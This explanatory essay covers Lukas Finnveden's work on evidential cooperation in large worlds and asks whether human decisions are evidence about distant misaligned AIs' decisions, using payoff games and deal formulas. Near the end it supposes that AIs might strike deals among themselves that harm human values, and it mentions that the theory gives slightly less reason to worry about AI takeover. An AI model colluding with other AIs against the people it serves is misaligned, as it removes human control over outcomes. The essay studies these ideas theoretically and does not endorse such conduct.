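# Lukas Finnveden on whether human choices are evidence about AIs' choices in evidential cooperation

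## Evidential cooperation and the question Finnveden asks

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea in decision theory about how to treat agents who are too far away ever to meet. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason alike, then one agent's decision to promote the others' values is evidence that they, facing a similar decision, promote its values too. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality. Some of the distant agents may be AIs whose values differ greatly from what their makers intended. Lukas Finnveden, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered this harder case in a 2023 Substack post, *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*, which asks whether a human's decision can be evidence about what such an AI does.

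### Playing against a near-copy

A disagreement about what counts as a reason to act underlies ECL. Causal decision theory is the rule that an agent should take the action that causes the best results. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should take the action that would be the best news about how things turn out, whether or not it causes them. The two rules usually lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal.

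In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden gives a version in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If neither learns the other's choice before deciding, Alice's payment has no effect on what Bob does, and she is $1 better off keeping her money whether or not he pays. By causal decision theory, she should therefore refuse. But if Bob is a near-copy of Alice who will reason as she does, he will almost certainly make the same choice. She can then expect to gain $2 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so by EDT she should pay.

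The likeness can be much looser than that. In Finnveden's example, Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she does, so her expected gain from cooperating is 50% × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The gain would fall to zero if the difference were only a third, or about 33 percentage points.

That difference is Alice's acausal influence over Bob, which is how much more likely she thinks he is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she doesn't, with no causal link between them. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, models it as a probability c that the other agent takes the action analogous to yours, and assumes that the other agent otherwise chooses independently. The two descriptions are equivalent. If Bob would cooperate with probability p when choosing independently, then he cooperates with probability c + (1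 − c)p when Alice does and (1 − c)p when she doesn't, and the difference is c.

A causal decision theorist will answer that Alice is paying a dollar for good news about Bob's choice, which she cannot affect. The usual reply is that some outcomes are unrealistic. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, argues that deterministic reasoners who follow the same decision algorithm in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions, so Alice is unlikely to keep her dollar and still collect three. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. Gloor adds that the situations must be similar in whatever affects the decision, especially the payoffs each player expects, but not in irrelevant details such as the color of the button they press. This condition is much harder to satisfy when one player is a human and the other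 is an AI.

Besides EDT, functional decision theory and some other rivals of causal decision theory support at least part of the reasoning for cooperation. But Finnveden mostly uses EDT to frame his question, which is whether human choices are evidence about AIs' choices.

### From one opponent to a very large universe

Near-copies are scarce on Earth. Oesterheld addressed this by adding a claim from modern physics that we probably live in a very large universe or a multiverse. Some civilizations elsewhere would then have members who think about cooperation much as some humans do but care about different things. If humans take those agents' values into account, that is evidence that the agents take human values into account.

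The parties don't communicate, and nobody checks whether anyone else kept a bargain. Oesterheld pointed out in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* that a player in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy doesn't need to verify what the copy did. The player only needs to know, before choosing, that the copy reasons similarly about such problems. An agent X can also have reason to help Y while certain that Y can do nothing for X, because X's choice makes it more likely that third parties in a structurally similar position, who think about it in a similar way, will help X.

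The size of the universe also matters because a large universe can contain many agents who are only partly similar to the chooser. A choice is the strongest evidence about agents in exactly the chooser's position, but there are comparatively few of them. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* that most of a person's acausal influence comes through other agents, since weak evidence about a sufficiently larger number of agents adds up to more. ECL is therefore mainly about this wider population, and the example of a near-copy only introduces the logic.

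Finnveden gives the example of two factions, A and B, struggling for influence over the future of a planet. A supporter of A can put effort into the struggle or into something both factions value, such as lowering the risk of extinction. There are probably supporters of B on some distant planet who are in the reverse position and thinking about the same decision in a similar way. If the supporter of A works for the common good, A loses a little influence at home. But that choice is evidence that the distant supporters of B also work for the common good, in which case A gains a little influence on their planet. To the extent that these shifts in influence cancel, the net effect is more work on what both factions value. Finnveden says that how much effort to move out of the struggle depends on how the evidence about distant supporters of A compares with the evidence about distant supporters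 of B.

### What ECL requires

The argument gives people a reason to act only if they care about what happens outside our future light cone, the region that a signal from Earth can ever reach. ECL isn't meant to extend that region, but its benefits lie outside it, in what distant agents do on their own planets. Someone who doesn't care what happens there gains nothing from the arrangement. Finnveden uses the term "universe-wide values" for values on which effects outside the light cone would dominate, if our choices had large enough effects there. Few people have only such values. He thinks a mixture is more realistic, and for people with mixed values he means his conclusions as advice on what the universe-wide part should bargain for. When a commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, suggested that skeptics may not care much about distant events, one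 of its authors agreed that this would limit how much ECL matters for action.

The distant agents must also care about what happens throughout the universe. A civilization that cares only about its own neighborhood has no motive to go through this reasoning, so it faces no analogous decision, and Finnveden assumes that humans have no acausal influence over it.

Cooperation also requires gains from trade. If Alice's dollar had given Bob only a dollar, cooperating would not have made them better off, even if they had been perfect copies. Agents in different circumstances can sometimes do more for another value system than for their own with the same resources, which makes cooperation worthwhile. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) proposes a policy of benefiting the values of relevant other agents whenever we can do so more efficiently than we can benefit our own. The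 relevant agents are, to a first approximation, those who also practice ECL. We would be better off if everyone adopted this policy, so we have reason to adopt it if our doing so is evidence that enough others adopt it who would otherwise have done something worse for us.

The "if" in that last sentence introduces the remaining condition, that the choice is evidence about what others choose, specifically others with different values. Treutlein (2023), in *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes ECL as cooperation among "similar agents with differing values", and those two requirements are in tension. If a human's decision to help alien values were evidence only about agents who share human values, it would indicate that many like-minded agents are also giving something up, but not that the aliens are doing anything in return. A deal with AIs also requires the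 choice to be evidence about agents with a different kind of mind.

### The 2023 series

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published Oesterheld's paper, keeps a list of work on ECL, titled *Overview*. The list includes eight posts by Finnveden from 2023, and the group says there that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. The first post in the series, *Implications of ECL*, surveys what the idea might change in practice. Finnveden cross-posted it to LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where much of the debate about ECL takes place, and directed readers of both to his Substack for the rest.

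Two sequels examine particular implications in more depth. *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* discusses the case for making AI systems treat alien civilizations well, and *ECL with AI* discusses whether and how humans could help distant AIs. The EA Forum's short reference page, *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, dates *ECL with AI* to August 20, 2023. The more technical posts support these sequels. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out what a deal could look like between parties who face very different decisions. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, he examines how Alice's perceived influence over Bob changes when she can look at evidence before she acts.

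*Are our choices analogous to AI choices?* is one of the supporting posts. Finnveden linked to a July 2023 version of it in a draft of *Implications of ECL*, under the title *Can we influence distant AIs' choices?* In the published series, he refers readers to it where his conclusions depend on a link between human and AI decisions. This account of his position is based on the companion posts, where he states the question and his general leaning. "This is speculative stuff," he writes at the start of the series, and he is not particularly confident in any single claim.

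### Humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden sorts the possible beneficiaries into three classes and considers separately whether ECL gives us reason to care more about each class's universe-wide values.

Finnveden first considers cooperation with other humans, although he explains that nearly all the benefit comes through evidence that very distant actors behave more cooperatively. He starts there because values that some humans hold are the easiest to help. We know that evolved species, and minds very like our own, sometimes come to hold these values because some people on Earth do. Anyone who wants to benefit the values can support those people, listen to their advice or avoid conflict with them. His main example is two groups of people who prioritize the long-term future, one that mostly wants to bring about a very good future and one that mostly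 wants to prevent suffering.

For evolved aliens we have only rough guesses about what they want. They probably prefer more space to less, and would rather deal with cooperative neighbors than with belligerent ones. Finnveden nevertheless tries to estimate how much ECL should raise our concern for them, by comparing a benefit to our own values with a benefit to the values of a randomly chosen civilization. Let f be the average overlap between its values and ours. Without ECL, a unit of benefit to the random civilization is worth f to us. With ECL, that figure is multiplied by

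1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

where a is our average acausal influence over civilizations when each counts in proportion to its overlap with our values, and b is the average when each counts in proportion to its lack of overlap. Finnveden guesses that f is about 18% and that b is a third of a, which makes the multiplier about 2.5. He calls these numbers "terrible" and expects that more thought would leave him somewhere between 1.5 and 10. The structure is more instructive than the result. If b were zero, so that our choices told us nothing about agents with other values, the multiplier would be exactly 1 and ECL would add nothing.

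Finnveden calls an AI misaligned if its values differ greatly from what the evolved species that first created it intended, whether or not humans would approve of those values. If aliens build an AI that faithfully shares their values, that AI is aligned, even if those values are repugnant to us. Such an AI doesn't need a separate category, because benefiting its values is the same as benefiting the values of the aliens who made it.

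Finnveden asks why the universe should divide along lines that happen to be on people's minds at the moment. He answers that the division does not depend on anything very peculiar to Earth, only on intelligent creatures evolving by natural selection and then designing other intelligent creatures, which may or may not share their goals. He allows that there could be strange agents who fit neither description, and that his estimates would leave out most of what matters if most of the effects of our actions came through them.

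Finnveden considers misaligned AIs separately from evolved aliens for two reasons. First, AI progress is fast and he is not fully confident that humanity will create and empower only aligned systems, so humans may soon have unusual opportunities to help or harm the values of misaligned ones. Second, aliens probably have minds more like ours and face more similar decisions, which makes the case for correlation with them stronger. He therefore set our influence over misaligned AIs to zero in his estimate for the aliens. He thinks including misaligned AIs would at most double the value of making AI behave well toward distant civilizations in general, because AI-controlled civilizations are probably not much more numerous than others and the argument for cooperating with them is weaker.

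So the link to AIs matters most for decisions that bear on AI values. If the link holds, and only then, ECL gives humans some reason to build AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it is more likely to pursue things that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. In that case humans would also have a reason to worry slightly less about an AI takeover, though Finnveden doubts that this could make work against misalignment less than half as valuable as it seemed before.

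In the game between near-copies, it is obvious which of Bob's actions corresponds to paying a dollar. A human who is deciding how to build AI and an AI that already controls a distant civilization have no such obvious match between their options. Any cooperation between them depends on each having an analogous action, one that corresponds in its own situation to what the other is considering. Finnveden asks whether, despite this difference, our acting to benefit the values of distant misaligned AIs is evidence that they act to benefit ours.

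## Whether a human choice is evidence about an AI's choice

Finnveden says that we might not be similar enough to distant misaligned AIs for the argument to work, and he is uncertain whether ECL gives us any reason to care more about their values. He thinks the case for cooperating with misaligned AIs is weaker than the case for cooperating with pre-AGI civilizations (evolved species that, like humanity now, have not yet built artificial general intelligence). In a footnote to his post on distant civilizations, however, he limits this judgment to the current state of the arguments. On reflection, he might come to think that both kinds of cooperation are about equally reasonable.

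Whether human choices are evidence about AIs' choices matters a good deal if AIs make many of the large decisions elsewhere in the universe. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to eventually create AI more intelligent than themselves, because evolved minds are not well suited to frequent maintenance or improvement.

### Different minds

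Prediction, as well as similar reasoning, could lead agents who never interact to cooperate. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden notes that a player in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate because it thinks the other player will predict this and cooperate in return. An advanced AI might be good at such predictions, but Finnveden sets them aside in that post. He assumes that decisions are correlated only because the agents believe they might be following similar algorithms, which would make them likely to take analogous actions.

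On this assumption, a human and an AI can be very different overall, as long as they are alike in how they decide whether to help agents with other values. Finnveden points to differences in minds and decisions that are reasons to doubt this similarity.

Finnveden says little in the companion posts about how the minds differ, but he does discuss cooperation between humans with different values. He considers it relatively well supported, partly because such people have thought about ECL in similar ways. Nobody has observed how evolved aliens think about ECL, although natural selection produced their minds as well as ours. For AIs designed by another species, we lack both such observations and a shared kind of origin.

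The AIs may also be far more capable than we are. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden asks whether people can treat their own rough, good-faith attempts to work out a fair deal as evidence that others use much more advanced versions of the same method. He also asks what happens if more sophisticated agents would change the method a lot on reflection. He leaves both questions open. If the answer to the first is no, a person's choice to accept ECL after reading a few essays is little evidence of what an AI that has studied the subject exhaustively would choose.

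Finnveden notes that, by default, AIs might not have universe-wide values and might not be sympathetic to ECL. A human's choice won't make an AI that lacks either one more likely to cooperate. Suppose that one misaligned AI in ten both cares about the whole universe and takes ECL seriously, and that a human's choice makes each of those 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The choice then makes the average misaligned AI only half a percentage point more likely to cooperate. The human can still cooperate with the one in ten, but the low average affects whose values the human should help. Finnveden counts it as slightly good, on ECL grounds, for a misaligned AI to get what it wants only if many distant ECL-sympathetic AIs share its values.

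### Different decisions

People today are deciding how to build AI, while an AI that already controls a civilization is deciding what to do with its resources. Finnveden draws a similar contrast between the present and the future. Future actors will face immediate decisions about what to do with the universe, and they should take into account what other civilizations would prefer. We can focus on handing the future to a competent and healthy civilization and leave such decisions to it.

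A human developer might, for example, put some effort into shaping an AI so that, if it turns out misaligned, it pursues something that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. The effort achieves its aim only if alignment fails and the shaping works. An AI in power might set aside some of the matter and energy it controls for something humans value. It would certainly give up those resources, and it could see what they achieved.

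When Finnveden estimated how much more ECL should make us care about evolved aliens, he had to consider how different two actions can be and still count as analogous. Other civilizations might face the same decision we do, about how to divide effort between aligning AI with their own values and making it cooperative toward distant civilizations, or their options might be quite different. Even then, he thinks their decisions could be analogous enough to ours if they are also choosing between helping a broad variety of values and helping only their own, and are making similar calculations. He calls this assumption "a bit shaky" but acceptable for a first analysis.

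An AI in power could fit that looser description, since it can also spend its resources on its own values alone or on a broader range. But the description may not capture what settles the decision. If the human decides mainly by asking whether to be the kind of agent who helps other value systems, the AI can ask the same thing. But if the human mainly weighs the details of a research budget, the AI may face no similar decision for the human's choice to be evidence about. Finnveden therefore looks for the analogy in how each agent chooses, more than in the resulting acts.

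Humans and AIs in power will also know different things. Finnveden expects future actors to know much more than we do about which other value systems exist. Under EDT, knowing more can be a disadvantage, because an agent can influence only what it has not yet learned about. Finnveden illustrates this with Alice, Bob and Carol, who stand in a circle and consider themselves fairly similar. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right, but first learns whether that person has already paid. (A randomly chosen player starts, and gets a random report.) Alice, with Carol on her right and Bob on her left, already has good evidence about what Carol did, so her own choice adds little to it. But her choice is still significant evidence about Bob's, since she has learned nothing about what he did.

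Alice should pay Carol in this game, even though Alice has little influence over Carol, because paying is evidence that Bob pays Alice. Finnveden thinks that, more generally, EDT recommends helping agents who believe they can influence you, as long as there is a closed circle of agents, possibly just two, in which each believes it can influence the next.

An AI in power may be in roughly the same position toward humans as Alice is toward Carol. It has probably learned how its own makers behaved before they built it, so its choices may tell it little more about how pre-AGI civilizations behave. But we have never observed an AI in its position, so we could reasonably think that we have some influence over AIs like it, while those AIs reasonably think that they have almost none over us. Our influence would not be enough for an exchange, because the AI would have no evidential reason to help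 us. If we influenced it to reason as we do, it would conclude that it should help someone else.

But the decision that matters might come earlier, before the AI has learned so much. An agent that follows EDT may want to replace itself with one that follows a different rule, and Finnveden examines which it would choose. In his example, Alice and Bob each pick a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. One program always refuses. The other takes into account how its choice correlates with its opponent's, and two such programs will almost certainly choose alike. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob picks the second program. If she picks it, it will pay, because it calculates the expected gain from paying as 50% × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice believes that her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob picks or what it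 does. She therefore expects to gain nothing from paying the $1, so she picks the program that always refuses.

Finnveden suspects that, in general, an EDT agent wants its successor to help those the agent itself was correlated with when it made the change, whatever new correlations the successor has. If distant AIs redesign themselves this way, humans would need to resemble the early AI that decides how its successors will reason more than the powerful AI that eventually controls the resources. An early AI may know less about other civilizations and control fewer resources, so its position would be somewhat closer to ours.

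### The argument that everyone can follow

The best reason to expect correlation despite all this is that the argument for ECL is much the same whatever an agent values. Finnveden makes this point about two groups of people who prioritize the long-term future. Upside-focused people want a very good future, and downside-focused people want to prevent suffering. Suppose an upside-focused person decides to help downside-focused values. This is some evidence that distant upside-focused people do the same, which sets back upside-focused values somewhat, and some evidence that distant downside-focused people help upside-focused values in return. Finnveden reasons that since both groups have nearly the same argument for helping each other, one person's response to it should be about equally strong evidence of how each group responds.

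The reasoning broadly carries over to AIs. An AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips can consider whether the universe is large, whether it contains similar reasoners with other goals and whether there are gains from trade. None of these steps requires caring about humans or paperclips. Finnveden cites a section of Oesterheld's 2017 paper on the orthogonality of rationality and values, the idea that how well an agent pursues its goals is independent of what those goals are. Orthogonality makes it possible for an AI with strange values to reason about cooperation as some humans do, but it doesn't establish that many AIs do so, and a human would need to believe that to expect much in return.

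Finnveden also gives a counter-argument. Most of what people know about how others respond to ECL comes from watching others decide, so their own decision adds little evidence about how others respond in general. It may, however, reveal how agents who are especially similar to them, in especially similar situations, tend to feel about such arguments. Sharing the same values may be an important part of that similarity.

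This objection also applies beyond near-copies. Finnveden hypothesizes that a fairly broad class of agents shares some key features with the person deciding, and that values are one of those features or tend to accompany them. If so, a human's decision to help AI values would mostly be evidence about other agents with human values.

Which side is right depends on what makes people accept or reject ECL. If they decide mainly on the logic, their acceptance should be evidence about anyone able to follow it, including AIs. If they decide mainly because of temperament or a prior liking for impartial ethics, their acceptance is evidence about agents with the same temperament or liking, and there is no obvious reason for AIs to have either. Finnveden says he offers some replies to the counter-argument in *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*, where similar considerations arise. He also says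 correlation with AIs is less likely than correlation with humans who have different values.

Finnveden's actions seem to him to be somewhat weaker evidence about humans who don't share his values than about those who do, but not enormously weaker. Taking his uncertainty into account, he guesses that they provide at least 10% as much evidence, and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about the others' values as about his own.

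An example shows how the second figure follows from the first. Suppose there are two sets of values, each held by the same number of distant people, and each person can either benefit their own values by x units or benefit the other values by one unit. Let c be my influence over each person who shares my values, and rc my influence over each person who doesn't. If I benefit my own values, I gain cx for every distant person who shares them. If I benefit the other values, I gain rc for every person who holds them, since they are then more likely to benefit mine. Helping the other side is better for my values whenever x is less than r. With r at 10%, I should help the other side whenever the same effort does more than ten times as much good for their values as for mine.

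Finnveden's 10% figure is for humans only, and he gives no equivalent for AIs. His estimate for evolved aliens excludes misaligned AIs. The closest he comes is an upper limit, as he would be surprised if ECL recommended giving a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own. His reason is that benefits to AIs should count for less to the extent that AIs correlate with us less than agents with our values do.

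### If EDT is common among AIs

A human could still have more influence over AIs than over other evolved creatures in some circumstances. Finnveden imagines a person who favors EDT and believes that many AIs use it but almost no pre-AGI actors do. This person might think that their choices are better evidence about the average AI than about the average pre-AGI actor. Finnveden replies that the AIs would also doubt that they could influence pre-AGI actors, so their influence on those actors would be proportionally smaller.

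We can check the reply with some invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of AIs and 5% of pre-AGI actors follow EDT, and that any EDT follower who cooperates makes every other EDT follower 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate but has no influence over anyone else. A human who follows EDT then has an influence of 8 points over the average AI and 0.5 points over the average pre-AGI actor, or 16 times as much over AIs. An AI that follows EDT has the same influence as the human over each group, so its influence over pre-AGI actors is 1/16 of its influence over other AIs, and the two ratios multiply to 1.

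The product matters because a deal has to be worthwhile for both sides. Finnveden thinks it should be below 1 in all reasonable situations, since agents generally have more influence over those who are more like them. That holds here only if the difference between human and AI minds reduces their influence over each other beyond the effect of their choice of decision theory. If it halves that influence, the ratios become 8 and 1/32, and the product falls to 1/4. The proportion of EDT followers cancels out in both versions, so a human who discovers that EDT is very common among AIs has found more agents to influence, but has no better basis for a deal with them. Finnveden says he hasn't worked out exactly what conditions the agents' beliefs must satisfy for the product to stay below 1.

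Today's language models provide little evidence about how common EDT is among distant AIs. Researchers can give a model Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, and record whether the model favors the evidential or the causal answer. But these models learned from human writing, which includes decades of argument about such problems, so a model that agrees with human supporters of EDT may have picked up the view from them. An AI that aliens trained on their own records would not have learned from us. A model may also endorse one rule in its answers and follow another when it acts. And an AI that starts out with EDT may, like Alice, have reason to replace it.

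## How much correlation a deal with AIs would need

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden addresses the fact that humans and AIs have different options by counting ways of deciding as actions. An AI that controls a galaxy has no research budget to reallocate, but both it and a human can resolve to be more inclined to help other value systems, or to avoid doing them large harm. If everyone involved kept these resolutions, everyone could gain.

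Resolving to be more helpful leaves open how helpful to be, so he also proposes a more abstract procedure. An agent considers everyone else who is deciding what to do, and looks for a joint policy with a recommended action for each of them. Every agent, including this one, must expect its own values to do better if it follows the procedure than if it only pursues those values and ignores acausal reasons to cooperate. To check this, the agent has to estimate how much influence it has over the others, and how much they think they have over it and over each other. The policy should also be easy for many agents to settle on independently, for example because it divides the gains fairly and leaves no way to make one party better off without making another worse off.

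Under such a policy, a human might put some effort into shaping how AIs behave if alignment fails, while a distant AI sets aside some matter for things humans value. These acts differ, but they are analogous because each agent found its part by the same procedure. Finnveden thinks that one agent's choice to follow the procedure could be good evidence that others follow it, since the argument for doing so is general. An agent following it departs from its own interests only where it expects its values to gain, which is equally attractive whatever the agent's situation. If the agents have no influence over each other, following the procedure just means that each pursues its own values.

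### A deal between two agents

Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Neither sees the other's choice before making their own, and each thinks that doing their part of a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to do theirs. Alice gains in expectation if Bob's part is to send more than $2, since 50% × $2 equals the $1 she pays. Bob gains if his part is to send less than $2.50, since he expects 50% × $5 = $2.50 from Alice's part. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which leaves each of them about $0.17 better off in expectation.

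The general condition for a deal uses six quantities:

- cAB is the influence Alice thinks she has over Bob, and cBA is the influence Bob thinks he has over Alice.
- lA is what Alice loses by doing her part, and gB is what Bob gains from it.
- lB is what Bob loses by doing his part, and gA is what Alice gains from it.

Alice benefits if cAB × gA > lA, and Bob benefits if cBA × gB > lB. Now let Bob scale his part up or down by a factor k, so that he loses k × lB and Alice gains k × gA. Alice needs k to be more than lA/(cAB × gA), and Bob needs it to be less than (cBA × gB)/lB. There is a k that suits them both whenever Alice's minimum is below Bob's maximum, which is the case when

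cAB × cBA × (gB/lA) × (gA/lB) > 1

Alice's leverage is gB/lA, the benefit she can give Bob divided by what she loses by giving it. Bob's leverage is gA/lB. A deal is possible when the product of both influences and both leverages exceeds 1. In the dollar game, this product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

The condition divides Alice's gain by her own loss and Bob's gain by his, so it doesn't require a common scale for their values, such as an exchange rate between paperclips and human lives. Large leverage on one side can make up for small leverage on the other. But if either influence is zero, as it might be for an AI that has already learned how civilizations like ours behave, no amount of leverage is enough for a two-way deal.

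### Deals in a large world

Two agents on their own need a lot of influence or leverage to make a deal. In Finnveden's main example, Alice cares only about paperclips and lives in a world where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob lives far away and cares only about staples, and in his world both cost $6. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, so her leverage is 6, while Bob's is 1. If each has an influence of 0.1 over the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, and no deal is possible.

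Suppose instead that the universe contains a huge number of paperclip maximizers in Alice's position and a huge number of staple maximizers in Bob's. Each agent has an influence of 0.2 over others with the same values and still 0.1 over those on the other side. The paperclips Alice gives up in her own world now hardly matter to her compared with what all the others do. Her main cost of following the deal is that other paperclip maximizers become more likely to follow it too, and so to make fewer paperclips. Low influence therefore reduces the cost of the deal as well as the benefit.

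Let nA be the number of agents with Alice's values and nB the number with Bob's. Let cAA be the influence that each agent on Alice's side has over the others on that side, and cBB the same for Bob's side. The deal is good for Alice's values if

nB × cAB × gA > nA × cAA × lA

and good for Bob's values if

nA × cBA × gB > nB × cBB × lB

If one side can scale its part as before, a deal is possible when the product of the two left-hand sides exceeds the product of the two right-hand sides. Both products contain nA × nB, which cancels, leaving

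(cAB × cBA)/(cAA × cBB) × (gA × gB)/(lA × lB) > 1

With the numbers above, this is (0.01/0.04) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

The number of agents on each side still affects the terms. If the two sides have equal numbers, each staple maximizer must give up between two and three staples for every paperclip a paperclip maximizer gives up. If there are ten times as many staple maximizers, each has to give up only a tenth as much. The two sides have to agree on the numbers, but they might not. Finnveden points out that each agent could reasonably take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common.

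A deal doesn't require a very large universe. Finnveden notes that the formula also covers small worlds if cAA and cBB are averages that include each agent's influence of 1 over itself. With one agent on each side, both averages are 1 and the formula reduces to the two-party condition. With the influences in the example, a deal becomes possible once each side has 18 agents.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds the same pattern in a more general model. When there are many players, each can ignore what it produces for itself in its own universe. Its decision then depends on whether the expected gains from other types of agent outweigh the expected losses from compromises by agents of its own type.

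So a deal with AIs doesn't require humans to have much influence over them in absolute terms. The large-world condition depends on how influence between humans and AIs compares with influence within each group. Halving every estimate of a human's influence, over humans and AIs alike, wouldn't change whether the condition is met. Finnveden expects influence between the groups to be smaller in general than influence within them, so leverage has to make up the difference.

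In an example not taken from Finnveden, suppose humans and AIs each have a tenth as much influence on the other group as on their own. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1/100, so the combined leverage must exceed 100. One way to meet this is for each side to be able to give the other just over ten units of benefit for every unit it gives up. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, the requirement would be even stricter.

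Leverage of ten is easiest to find when the amounts spent on the other side's goals are small. An agent that has spent nearly everything on its own goals may get little from the last unit, while the same unit could be the first that anyone nearby has spent on the other side's. Treutlein models this with two types of agent who can each invest in either type's values, with returns that grow as the square root of the investment. As each type assigns a lower probability to the other's existence, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of that probability. With logarithmic returns, they fall more slowly. He argues that the model can handle doubts about whether the others are similar enough to cooperate in the same way.

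Under the square-root version, with a tenfold gap in influence, each side should spend about 1% of its resources on the other's values and would gain about 0.5%. With no gap, each would spend half its resources on the other's values and gain about 41%. Weak correlation might therefore leave room for a deal between humans and AIs, but only a small one.

### Where the procedure breaks down

These calculations assume that everyone on a side is in exactly the same situation and has the same beliefs about their influence, and that all of this is common knowledge. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could work despite substantial variation, although fair deals would be harder to find. He is less sure what happens when everyone makes wild guesses about what others believe, and about what those others think everyone else believes. For example, a human who wants a deal with distant AIs has to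 guess how much influence those AIs think they have over humans.

Agents who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how to split the gains. Treutlein suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the game where Alice can give Bob $5, this rule would have Bob send $2.25 instead of the $2.33 that equalizes their gains. That difference is harmless because Alice pays her dollar either way, but a larger one could leave somebody worse off than with no deal. Treutlein raises the same worry about a simpler rule, which puts everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximizes their sum.

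Another problem is that the procedure only compares cooperating with everyone to cooperating with no one, and agents have other options. Finnveden shows this with a game between Dana, Eli and Frank, who each have a button they can press. Dana's button takes $1 each from herself and Frank and gives Eli $3. Eli's button takes $1 each from himself and Frank and gives Dana $3. Frank's button takes $1 from himself and gives Dana and Eli $1 each. Players can also transfer money to each other.

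If only Dana and Eli press their buttons, they gain $2 each and Frank loses $2. If all three press, Dana and Eli gain $3 each and Frank loses $3. To make up Frank's loss, Dana and Eli would have to give him $3, which would leave them with $3 between them, less than the $4 they get if only they press.

An agent who followed the procedure exactly would expect a deal in which all three players gain. Finnveden thinks Dana and Eli are more likely to exclude Frank. Dana can reason that if she cooperates with Eli at Frank's expense, Eli will probably do the same, which is all she wants. Frank might still be better off helping them. If he assumes they will cooperate with each other, his help could be evidence that they will compensate him, so that he loses $1.50 instead of $2. But Finnveden doesn't know how to build this reasoning into a general procedure, or whether Frank could reasonably believe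 it.

Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no subgroup can make all its members better off by breaking away. He proves that a stable compromise always exists if each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the players, and any subgroup that breaks away expects the rest to respond with whichever of their efficient plans is worst for it. If the subgroup instead expects the rest to stop cooperating, a stable compromise may not exist. In Frank's game, for example, he would accept a loss of $1.50 if Dana and Eli would otherwise cooperate without him, but not if his leaving would end their cooperation.

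Humans could be in Frank's position. If AIs correlate much more with each other than with us, they might make deals among themselves that are bad for human values. We might then have reason to join a deal that leaves us worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### How much to care about distant civilizations

Nobody can list the agents that humanity might trade with, so Finnveden also takes a coarser approach. He compares benefiting our own values by x units with benefiting a random civilization's values by one unit, and from this he estimates that ECL makes benefits to a random distant civilization about 2.5 times as important.

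Let v(i) be the overlap between civilization i's values and ours, from 0 to 1, and let c(i) be our influence over it. If we benefit our own values, that is evidence that other civilizations benefit theirs, which is worth x × v(i) to us in each case. If we help a random civilization, that is evidence that others do likewise, which is worth f in each case, where f is the average overlap. When we add up these effects across all civilizations, the two options are equally good if

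x = f × Σc(i) / Σ(c(i) × v(i))

Without ECL, they would be equally good at x = f. ECL therefore multiplies the importance of helping a random civilization by our total influence divided by our influence weighted by overlap. This simplifies to Finnveden's formula,

1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (b/a)

where b/a compares our influence over civilizations that don't share our values with our influence over those that do. The calculation takes into account what we give up by helping others, including in distant places. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, which models a related choice, makes a similar point: taking one action is also evidence that other civilizations don't take the alternatives.

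Finnveden estimates f at about 18% by averaging over two possibilities. He gives a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism. In that case, he guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would share them. Otherwise, he expects to have complex values and to value benefits to other evolved civilizations at 10% of benefits to his own. The weighted average is ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10%, or about 18%. If b/a is about ⅓, ECL raises the weight of a random civilization's values from 18% of our own to about 45%.

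The increase depends a lot on how much someone already cared about aliens. With the same b/a, a person who gave aliens' values a weight of 1% would move to 34%, a 34-fold increase, while one who started at 50% would only move to 67%. If our influence didn't depend on shared values at all, b would equal a and the multiplier would be 1/f. A multiplier of 10, the top of Finnveden's range of 1.5 to 10, therefore requires an overlap of 10% or less, unless we have more influence over civilizations that don't share our values.

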